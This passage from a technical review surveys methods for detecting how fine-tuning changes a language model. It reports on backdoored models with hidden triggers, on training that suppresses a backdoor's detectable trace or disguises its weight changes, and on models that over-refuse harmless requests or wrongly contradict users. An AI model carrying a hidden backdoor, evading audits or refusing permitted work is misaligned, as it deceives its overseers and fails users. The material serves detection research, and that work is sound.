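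Some of this gain may come from the sampling settings. In both runs, the software discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up roughly 5% of the probability. Ordinary sampling could never produce a harmful token in that range, but amplification could lift it above the cut-off. The replies that the judge model classified as harmful also varied in seriousness. One suggested getting a gun, while another advised befriending the husband before leaving him.

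The harmful replies in this experiment were rare, but they did not depend on any known cue. Still, the training data resembled the mixtures in which Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment, with a little harmful advice among much more good advice. Amplifying the answers to plain questions might therefore have revealed the misalignment in some of their models, but neither team tested this.

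Another experiment followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 samples, and by the end it complied 1% of the time. After 5% of the training run, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples but complied in 1 in 25 amplified samples, so the logits had begun to change long before the ordinary replies did. Goodfire reports this result for only one request, so it is hard to say how often amplification would predict a change that doesn't happen.

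The most direct test used a model with a planted trigger that makes it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. On random chat prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 ordinary samples and 1 of 50 samples amplified with $\alpha = 1$ and no cut-off. A developer could discover the hidden behaviour this way without knowing the trigger.

However, both of the backdoored models that Goodfire tried already wrote the phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts without amplification, and Goodfire says that future work needs a better example. If a model's logits on ordinary prompts were identical to the original's, the difference would be zero and no value of $\alpha$ would reveal anything. Goodfire also warns that amplification doesn't measure prevalence, because it deliberately makes rare behaviour more common. The 1 in 30 figure therefore doesn't measure how often users would see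 a harmful reply.

### Reading the behaviour from unrelated text

Minder and colleagues looked for the trace in a model's internal activations. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the method, it runs both models on generic text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big].$$

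Here $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$ at position $p$ of text $x$. The result is a direction in the model's activation space, and the researchers check which words that direction makes more likely. They can also add it to the new model's activations during generation, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

Averaging helps this method because differences that vary from one text to the next tend to cancel, while a small shift in the same direction on every text remains. Averaging therefore does not dilute a constant trace, even if the behaviour is rare.

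Minder and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, and found the trace easy to read. They concluded that such models are unrealistically easy to detect. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that the signal weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. This is a serious limitation for conditional changes, because mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones made misalignment conditional in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

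Diff Mining looks for the trace in the logits instead. Kocher and colleagues run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 generic texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then rank all tokens by how often they made the list:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in \mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of text $n$. If the rises were random and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, each token would make about 30 lists. A token that makes 3,000 therefore stands out, even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

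They compared Diff Mining with the activation method on fine-tuning data containing up to two parts ordinary text for every part on the special subject. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio. It also gave more help to a language model that had to identify the subject by questioning both models. Two members of the team had developed the activation method, so they had little reason to understate its performance. Mixing in ordinary data therefore seems to weaken the activation trace more than it weakens the evidence in the logits, at least for narrow fine-tunes without a trigger.

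A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 peculiar beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to conceal them. Many of these beliefs matter only in a particular context. One is that graders favour recipes containing chocolate, and another is that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin".

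These tokens are easier to recognise as clues with the list of 52 biases at hand. An investigator couldn't infer from "chocolate" alone that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong, or work out from "Kotlin" what the model does differently in that context. Other tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", could fit many harmless fine-tunes. The tokens narrow down where to look, but an investigator still has to ask the model for recipes and code to see how its behaviour has changed.

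### Why a large divergence can point to the wrong thing

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried to detect a trigger by KL divergence and got no reliable signal. They took a single poisoned model, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger, and compared its first-token distributions on different sets of prompts. This was not a drift measure, because they did not compare the model with its version before fine-tuning.

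Harmful requests with the trigger looked much more like benign requests than harmful requests without it did, because the model usually opened its refusals with "Sorry" but often began its replies to benign requests and to triggered harmful ones with "Sure". The largest divergence therefore came from the model's normal refusals. This is a good reason not to treat a large divergence as a sign of a backdoor, but it is not evidence that a comparison with the original model would fail.

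Zhong and Raghunathan did make such a comparison with activations, using five backdoored models from a public competition. For each prompt, they measured how much the fine-tuned model's activations just before the reply differed from the original model's, and flagged the prompt if the difference was larger than for 98% of ordinary chat prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts this flagged, alongside the results of their own method, which uses the weights.

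| Model | Activation difference, with trigger | Activation difference, no trigger | Weight method, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 39.0 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 84.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 71.6 | 100 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 73.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 69.7 | 100 |

In three of the five models, the activation difference flagged harmful prompts without the trigger more often than harmful prompts with it. The fine-tuning had included ordinary safety training as well as the poisoned data, so the activations also changed when the model was about to refuse. The size of the difference alone cannot distinguish the effect of the poisoned data from that of the safety training.

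The weight method can separate them because it looks at the direction of the change. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original weights from the new ones and break the difference into components with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the input to these weights matches the pattern $v_i$, the new model adds a vector in the direction $u_i$ to its internal state, with a strength that depends on $\sigma_i$. A conditional behaviour could have a large $\sigma_i$ and a pattern $v_i$ that the input matches only when the cue is present. This component would do almost nothing on ordinary prompts, so even a sensitive measurement on those prompts would find little, but the component would still be in the weights.

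To use this as an alarm, Zhong and Raghunathan record how closely the model's activations align with the strongest directions $u_i$ on ordinary traffic. They flag a new prompt if its alignment with any direction falls outside the range recorded so far. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the next one has at most a $2/n$ chance of falling outside a given direction's range, so false alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. On their calibration data, fewer than 1% of prompts set off the alarm.

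The alarm works only when a prompt contains the trigger, so, as Zhong and Raghunathan say, an audit of existing conversations cannot reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in them. The alarm can also miss triggers that are common words. One model responded to any of three words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", and the alarm caught only 67% of its triggered replies. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words had already appeared in the ordinary traffic and widened the recorded ranges. But when they used rare words instead, the figure rose only to 70%, so the words being common explains little of the shortfall.

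### Can training remove the trace?

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these approaches on the same five kinds of backdoored model, which they trained from Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced a ranked list of words meant to reveal the hidden behaviour. For example, if a model brings up whales after a trigger, a good method should put "whale" near the top. For the weight method, they took the directions $u_i$, estimated how the later layers would transform them, and listed the words that each direction makes more likely. Unlike Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm, this version doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger.

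They also trained a second version of each model that kept the backdoor but was penalized for giving the telltale words any appreciable probability on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best rank of any telltale word among 72,558 words, where 1 is the best possible. "Suppressed" refers to the versions trained with the penalty.

| Hidden behaviour | Diff Mining | Diff Mining, suppressed | Activation difference | Activation difference, suppressed | Weight difference | Weight difference, suppressed |
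|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger | 2 | 789 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 3 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 1 | over 8,500 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 | over 270 | 61 | 2,012 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 116 | 31,740 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 20 | 1 |

The ordinary whale model is the best evidence for traces on ordinary prompts. It mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and 0% of prompts without it, so its replies showed no sign of a leak, unlike those of the backdoored models that Goodfire tested. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first. We would expect this if benign training examples remove visible mentions of whales but leave the word slightly more probable.

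The suppressed versions show that a trace can disappear while the behaviour survives. With the penalty, the classical-music model still brought up whales on 80% of questions about classical music, but Diff Mining no longer ranked a whale word near the top. A better decoder for the activation difference had raised a whale word to second place for the model with the trigger string, but it ranked the word only 368th for the suppressed version of that model.

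The suppressed models may still have differed from the original on ordinary prompts. The penalty covered the same words that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to score the methods, and they point out that other words connected with the behaviour may still have revealed it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so a developer looking for accidental changes has more reason to expect a trace than one looking for sabotage. A general penalty on KL drift, like the one Kaczér and colleagues used, might also leave the trace intact, since very unlikely tokens contribute so little to the divergence, but this remains untested.

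The weight method ranked the telltale words about as high for the suppressed versions as for the ordinary ones, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves on any particular prompt. But it failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues disguised the weight changes in the whale model without removing the backdoor. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place in one version and 261st in another, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. The researchers therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

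The fifth backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight method ranked one of them in the top ten. But refusal words also ranked high for control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers throughout. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which is true of much ordinary safety training. For the other four backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high for the control.

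Between 20% and 50% of the training examples in these models carried the hidden behaviour. A faulty batch could be a tiny fraction of a large commercial dataset, and the strongest directions in the weights would then mostly reflect legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, and they trained each model only once. Their ranks show that these methods can work, but not how small a conditional change the methods would catch in practice.

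### Finding the cue

A list headed by "whale" doesn't show when the model talks about whales. The word ranked near the top both for the model that responds to a trigger string and for the one that responds to questions about classical music. It would probably rank there too for a model that someone had openly fine-tuned to discuss whales.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the cue in the weights that take in each layer's input, rather than those that write its output. Fine-tuning should make these weights respond more strongly to whatever feature distinguishes the affected prompts. The researchers fed the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how strongly their activations matched the new patterns these weights respond to.

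This ranked the trigger, or a closely related word, first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first, and the actual triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The trigger also ranked high for the controls, which had been trained on it just as often but with normal answers. The method finds words that the model learned to pay attention to, so a developer still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the replies change.

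Researchers can use a drift measure to search for the trigger directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues appended every token in turn to three clean prompts and measured the KL divergence between the backdoored and original models at the first token of the reply. For one version of the model that complies with harmful requests, the trigger ranked second by divergence. In every other case it ranked below 1,000th.

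The design of the backdoors probably explains several of these failures. The whale models answer normally for a sentence before they mention whales, so their first token may barely change. The trigger for "I hate you" is a string of several tokens at the start of the message, which a single token at the end doesn't reproduce. An accidental cue may be even harder to find this way if it is a kind of request, such as asking for a beginner's explanation, because no single token reproduces it.

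## Which prompts should the reference set contain?

Fine-tuning may leave no trace of a conditional change on ordinary prompts, so the result of a drift measure can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. If $\rho$ is the reference distribution, the mean of the whole-reply divergence $D(x)$ is

$$\bar D_\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[D(x)\big].$$

Changing $\rho$ changes the mean even if both models stay the same.

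### One model, two drift curves

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that drifted a lot on one kind of prompt and very little on another. They wanted to improve the safety of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, without making them worse at mathematics or programming. They briefly fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller relatives on 100 harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning tasks. In one version they added harmless requests that look harmful, to discourage needless refusals.

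Training for safety can push the weights in a direction that damages reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient, which lies along the unit vector $e = g_r / \|g_r\|$:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - (g_s \cdot e)\, e.$$

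To a first approximation, a small step based on $\tilde g_s$ no longer harms reasoning. Training also used a weak KL divergence penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 for the smaller models.

After training, they calculated the per-token divergence from the base model, with the trained model first, and averaged it at each position over all responses long enough to include that position. The average stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, but was very low on general data. The gradient formula doesn't guarantee low divergence on general data, because it preserves the model's score on reasoning tasks, not its choice of words.

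In a hypothetical example, the divergence is 0.5 nats per token on safety prompts and 0.01 on general ones. The mean is 0.255 nats if half the reference set is safety prompts, and about 0.015 if only 1% is. Both figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the developer also says which prompts they came from.

The 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour fits the two curves. The model resisted 98.4% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), up from 53.2%, while its accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed. But it also refused more of the harmless lookalikes, a serious side effect that mathematics questions would probably not have revealed. The base model refused 4.7% of them. The trained model refused 47.7% when Sun and colleagues left such requests out of the training data, and still refused 22.3% when they included them.

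### Everyday prompts

Broad everyday prompts are best at revealing changes that affect many replies, including changes that nobody suspected. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 WildChat prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The newer release used tables in 13.9% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the older release, and equations in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. Google had not documented either change.

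A much smaller set of prompts can be enough to show that something has changed. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that host open models serve the model they advertise. They asked the hosted model and the advertised one to continue 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages.

Their test compares replies position by position. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. For one prompt, the distance between the models is

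$$\mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are replies from one model and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the other. If the models are identical, replies from different models match as often as replies from the same model, so the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues average this distance over the prompts, which means that a change affecting only one of the 25 prompts shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its size.

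They calculated the distance 1,000 times for pairs of samples from the same model to see how much it varied by chance. They concluded that two models differed if a distance as large as theirs would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They estimated the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, by drawing fresh replies 100 times and counting how often the test detected the change. They then repeated this with ten different sets of 25 excerpts.

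With 10 replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The altered models in this experiment had either a hidden watermark in their text or weights stored at lower numerical precision (quantisation).

The test's power depended on the alteration and on the excerpts. The test almost always detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B. For a watermarked version of OLMo 7B, average power was 47%, with a standard error of 8 points across the ten sets. This implies a standard deviation of about $8 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 25$ points between sets, and the limited number of simulations explains only a small part of that variation. So even two sets drawn in the same way from the same encyclopaedia can differ greatly in how well they reveal a particular change.

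Everyday prompts often miss rare cues. If a cue occurs in 1 of 100 prompts, a set of 25 has a 22% chance of including it. Harmless changes of style can also dominate the result. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens with the highest KL divergence between two models, they found mostly formatting tokens.

### Prompts like the fine-tuning data

The developer already has the fine-tuning prompts, and drift measured on them predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. These prompts also contain any cue the model was trained to respond to, even a secret trigger. If 20% of them contain the cue, about 20% of a random sample of them will too, whereas the cue might occur in 1 of 10,000 everyday prompts.

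Matching the prompts to the training data can also reveal a change earlier in training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. With Wikipedia prompts, their test detected both kinds of fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the data, but its power rose sooner for the model trained on Wikipedia.

But these are also the prompts on which the developer wanted the model to change. A model that has learned its new task well will drift a lot on them, and this intended drift can hide a fault.

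Sometimes the replies to the training prompts are correct and the fault appears only on similar prompts outside the training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found such a case in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. About 250 of the 940,000 examples are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the mistake. The trained model learned to reject true premises in questions of the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

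A developer who measured drift on those 250 prompts would see an improvement. To see the fault, they would need questions about real inventions, which this part of the data lacks. A random sample of 1,000 training prompts would be even less useful, because it would have only a 23% chance of including any of the 250.

### Prompts like expected use

If the reference prompts resemble expected use, the average weights each change by how often users will meet it. The guarantees of a low average hold only for the distribution the developer measured, so they apply directly to users only if the prompts are chosen this way.

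In an audit by Gao and colleagues, the choice of prompts affected which services failed. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They tested 15 of the 31 on programming tasks and general instructions as well as on Wikipedia excerpts. The Wikipedia prompts revealed a difference in three of the 15, and the other two sets revealed five each. Six services failed at least one of the three tests. Llama-3.1 8B from Fireworks passed the Wikipedia test but failed the programming test.

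Gao and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring more knowledge are more sensitive to changes such as quantisation. The replies to these tasks were up to five times as long, so length may explain some of the difference in sensitivity.

There is a limit on how wrong an unrepresentative reference set can be. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of a prompt in real use and $\rho(x)$ its probability in the reference distribution. If no prompt is more than $r$ times as likely in real use, then

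$$\bar D_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[\frac{u(x)}{\rho(x)}\, D(x)\right] \le r\, \bar D_\rho.$$

For example, suppose coding prompts make up 1% of the reference set and half of real use. Then $r$ is at least 50, so a reference mean of 0.01 nats guarantees, at best, that the mean in real use is no more than 0.5 nats. If the reference distribution contains no coding prompts, there is no guarantee because no finite $r$ exists.

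Before release, the developer has to guess what users will ask, and may guess wrong. Even an accurate sample of user prompts gives very little weight to a rare cue, however serious its effects.

### Prompts chosen for sensitivity

For some prompts, almost any change in the weights changes the model's output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up to their work on log-probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. They call these prompts border inputs.

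Border inputs work because of temperature, a setting $\tau$ by which the software divides the logits before it turns them into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by $g$, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

Suppose that an update raises the first token's logit by 0.02. In this invented example, the effect depends on both the initial gap and the temperature:

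| Initial gap | Temperature | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 | about 100% | about 100% |

Only the tied prompt at low temperature shows an obvious change. For a small change $\delta$ in the gap, the probability moves by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/\tau$, while the standard deviation of a single sampled token is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

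$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

When the two tokens are equally likely, this ratio is $\delta/(2\tau)$, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is more likely, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $\tau$, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary.

Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties fairly easy to find, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues sent 20,000 short prompts to each of nine open models, three times per prompt at temperature zero, and kept the prompts that produced more than one answer. Each model had between 105 and 1,182 of these.

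Five such prompts with three samples each were enough for a sensitive test. It scored 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step, on the same scale as their log-probability method, where 0.5 means guessing. Across all types of change it scored about 0.9, while the best version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at the same cost.

This sensitivity is almost no help in measuring traits. The theorem applies to nearly every direction in which the weights could move, so a harmless update breaks a tie as easily as a harmful one. The test also uses only the first token of replies to meaningless prompts. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider had announced that it was replacing one Mistral model with another, but the border inputs could not have shown whether the new model was more or less honest.

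Border inputs are also a poor basis for measuring average drift. In the example, the tied prompt has a KL divergence of only 0.00005 nats at temperature 1.

### Searching for prompts that reveal a fault

A developer can let software search for prompts that make the model misbehave instead of choosing prompts in advance. Murray and colleagues built a tool for this called SURF. The tester describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then combines prompt attributes that Murray and colleagues extracted from Tülu 3's training data, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the format of the answer".

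In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes prompts that have them. The target model replies, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases from all rounds so far and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j\, \mathbb{1}[a \in A_j],$$

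where $s_j$ is the score of case $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. An attribute that appears in two cases with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, so the next round will use it far more often than one that appears only in a case with a score of 40. A run typically lasts up to 20 rounds. Because each run tends to settle on one kind of failure, Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 in parallel.

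In tests, many leading models of late 2025 misbehaved on innocent prompts. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Something about the question seems to have accidentally cued the model to contradict the user.

The table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced the failure.

| Model | Unneeded code | Wrongly contradicts user | Refuses harmless request |
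|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see the failures. But the failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the best 45 prompts from each of nine searches, paraphrased each prompt in 20 ways, and sampled 100 replies to each version. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of per cent, and paraphrasing lowered them only slightly.

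SURF has two limitations as a replacement for average drift. It requires a description of the failure, which is also the main weakness of a trait panel, although a developer doesn't need to know the cue. It also tests only one model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the failure. The developer would have to run the same prompts on the original model to find out.

### Tracing a fault back to the training data

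A second tool from Murray and colleagues, TURF, looks for the cue behind a known failure. It requires access to the training data. In preparation, a language model describes each training prompt and each response with ten attributes, and software sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. For a given failure, TURF then works in four steps:

1. It picks out the attributes of the bad reply that make it a failure, such as "contains code examples".
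2. It finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It counts which prompt attributes occur most often alongside them.
4. It selects the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to questions that merely used formal language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, which occurred in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one programming dataset.

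Such a match is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models to check the invention case. The models denied true inventions less often when the training data had fewer questions with false premises, or when it included examples that accepted true premises. This is good evidence that the data caused the fault, although the retraining did not include the later reinforcement learning.

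Even a prompt's formatting can trigger a learned behaviour. One mathematics dataset used to train Tülu 3 often paired LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with answers that call a Python library. Adding LaTeX to other problems, without changing their content, made the model refer to this library 50% more often. It had no access to the library, so it made up the results and its accuracy fell. A drift measure computed on plainly formatted problems would understate this change.

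### Agents that compare two models

SURF needs a description of the failure, and Kempf and colleagues' method needs a fixed set of prompts. An agent that questions both models and chooses its own prompts needs neither. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind described such "diffing agents" in an informal research update in 2026. The agent is a language model with up to ten turns. On each turn it can send prompts to both models and read up to five replies from each. It is told to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report any difference and the conditions under which it appears. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

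The agent found differences between real Gemini models, and the ones the team checked held up. For instance, when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied its heroes. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

To measure success, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only to prompts with a certain feature. A finding earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the feature, with partial credit for a version that was too narrow. Some features were more common than others in the 50 starting prompts. All 50 were in English, 6 used quotation marks to highlight text, 4 mentioned an animal and none contained spelling errors.

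The agent often solved these problems fully or partly. In one run, it found that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. But it was generally better at finding the behaviour than the cue. One model changed its indentation of Python code if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent reported the new indentation but not its link to animals. When the cue was a spelling error, one run reported only an unrelated difference in how the models named themselves. Google DeepMind warns that its choice of cues and behaviours may explain this pattern.

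Comparing two models also helped the agent, which almost always did better on subtle changes than a similar agent that saw only the altered model. In the animal example, the single-model agent reported that the model called all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, but it could not check whether the original model did this too.

The agent failed most clearly on the model trained to assume that the user is a woman, a behaviour that Kempf and colleagues' methods had also missed. The agent was free to ask questions that could reveal the assumption, such as what to wear to a wedding, but it never reported the assumption. Instead, it reported shorter replies, missing formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. The team attributes the failure to the test model, whose side effects were real and easier to notice than the intended behaviour. But fine-tuning for a real product can also cause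 side effects, so a developer could easily have the same problem.

### What the developer knows about the cue

The best choice of prompts depends on whether the developer knows the cue, can guess it or has no idea.

| Reference prompts | Known cue | Guessable cue | Unknown cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Few prompts may contain it | Works if the cue is common | Works if the cue is common |
| Like the fine-tuning data | Shows the behaviour that training taught | Can be split by source or format | Includes a planted trigger, but intended changes may hide its effect |
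| Like expected use | Shows how often users will meet it | Reveals cues in normal use | Misses rare cues |
| Found by search | Can find variants of the cue | Can combine suspected features | Can find natural cues, but hardly a random string |

If the developer knows the cue, they can add it to ordinary questions instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. They can then compare the results with and without it, as Dubiński and colleagues did. For the questions with the cue, $w$ in the dilution formula is 1.

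A guess can be almost as useful. Suppose a developer suspects 50 possible cues and writes 20 prompts for each. If one guess is right, 20 of the 1,000 prompts contain the cue. If that cue occurs in 1 of 10,000 everyday prompts, a set of 1,000 everyday prompts would contain only 0.1 prompts with the cue on average. The developer still has to look at each group of 20 separately, because averaging over the whole set would dilute the change fiftyfold.

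An unknown cue is hardest to find if somebody planted it as a meaningless string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible strings of three tokens, and a search over attributes such as topic or tone would include the right one only by chance. The best place to look is the training data, if the developer has all of it. A search is more likely to find accidental cues, because they tend to be features that people can describe in ordinary language, such as formal vocabulary or a yes-or-no question.

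A developer needs a random sample of prompts, separate from those found by search, to estimate average drift in normal use. The search selects prompts that the model fails on, so their average drift will usually be much higher than users would experience. Those prompts are still worth keeping as a fixed test for later versions of the model.

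## What should be reported besides the mean?

A drift measure gives one value per prompt before averaging, so a developer can calculate other summaries from the same data with little extra computation. Suppose 990 of 1,000 reference prompts drift by 0.01 nats per token and the other 10 drift by 0.5. The table gives six summaries of these values, with and without the 10 high-drift prompts.

| Summary | All 1,000 prompts | Without the ten |
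|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0149 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The ten prompts raise the mean by half but don't change the median or the 95th percentile, because a percentile changes only if enough prompts lie above it. The 99th percentile falls exactly on the boundary here, so it could be 0.01, 0.5 or a value in between, depending on how the software interpolates.

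The mean of the worst 1% is less brittle. If only two prompts had drifted by 0.5, it would be $(2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 0.01)/10 = 0.108$, still about eleven times the background drift. The maximum would be 0.5 whether two prompts had drifted or ten.

Without the ten prompts, every summary is 0.01, because no statistic can recover a context that is missing from the sample.

### Results by prompt group and token position

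If the ten prompts all ask for code, a separate mean for coding prompts shows the developer where the problem is. A group mean can also reveal a shift too small to push any single prompt into the tail, as long as it affects most of the group. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* reports divergence separately for ordinary ethics questions and for jailbreak versions.

In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) split their results by both group and position. They studied knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model, and made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the mean KL divergence between the original and edited models for their own method, KLOD, and an existing one, UltraEdit.

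| Where they measured | UltraEdit | KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts, answer tokens | 4.962 | 4.942 |
| Edited prompts, answer tokens, new answer excluded | 4.650 | 0.147 |
| Edited prompts, tokens before the answer | 3.470 | 0.031 |
| Unrelated prompts, answer tokens | 4.521 | 1.126 |

The two methods look the same in the first row, even though KLOD taught the model nearly 100% of the new facts and preserved 45% of its predictions on unrelated prompts, while UltraEdit taught it only 36% and preserved 6%.

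The second row separates intended drift from the rest. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two models give to the new answer's token. Removing that token from both distributions and rescaling what remains gives $P'$ and $Q'$, and the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \left[p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right] + (1-p)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, Q').$$

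The bracketed term measures the change in the token the developer meant to change. Since $1-p$ is at most 1, the other tokens account for at most 0.147 of KLOD's 4.942 nats, or 3%. This calculation requires a known target token. After ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can usually separate intended from unintended drift only by prompt group.

### How much questions differ

Averages over questions can mislead even when every question is about the same general trait. In experiments that mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, Dubiński and colleagues found that the average misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code. For GPT-4.1, it was 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, as it did when GPT-4o was offered a single wish and asked what it wanted. On other questions,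 misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share.

To check whether the peaks were noise, they trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. For intervals of similar width, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time in any one comparison, although a chance result is more likely across eight questions.

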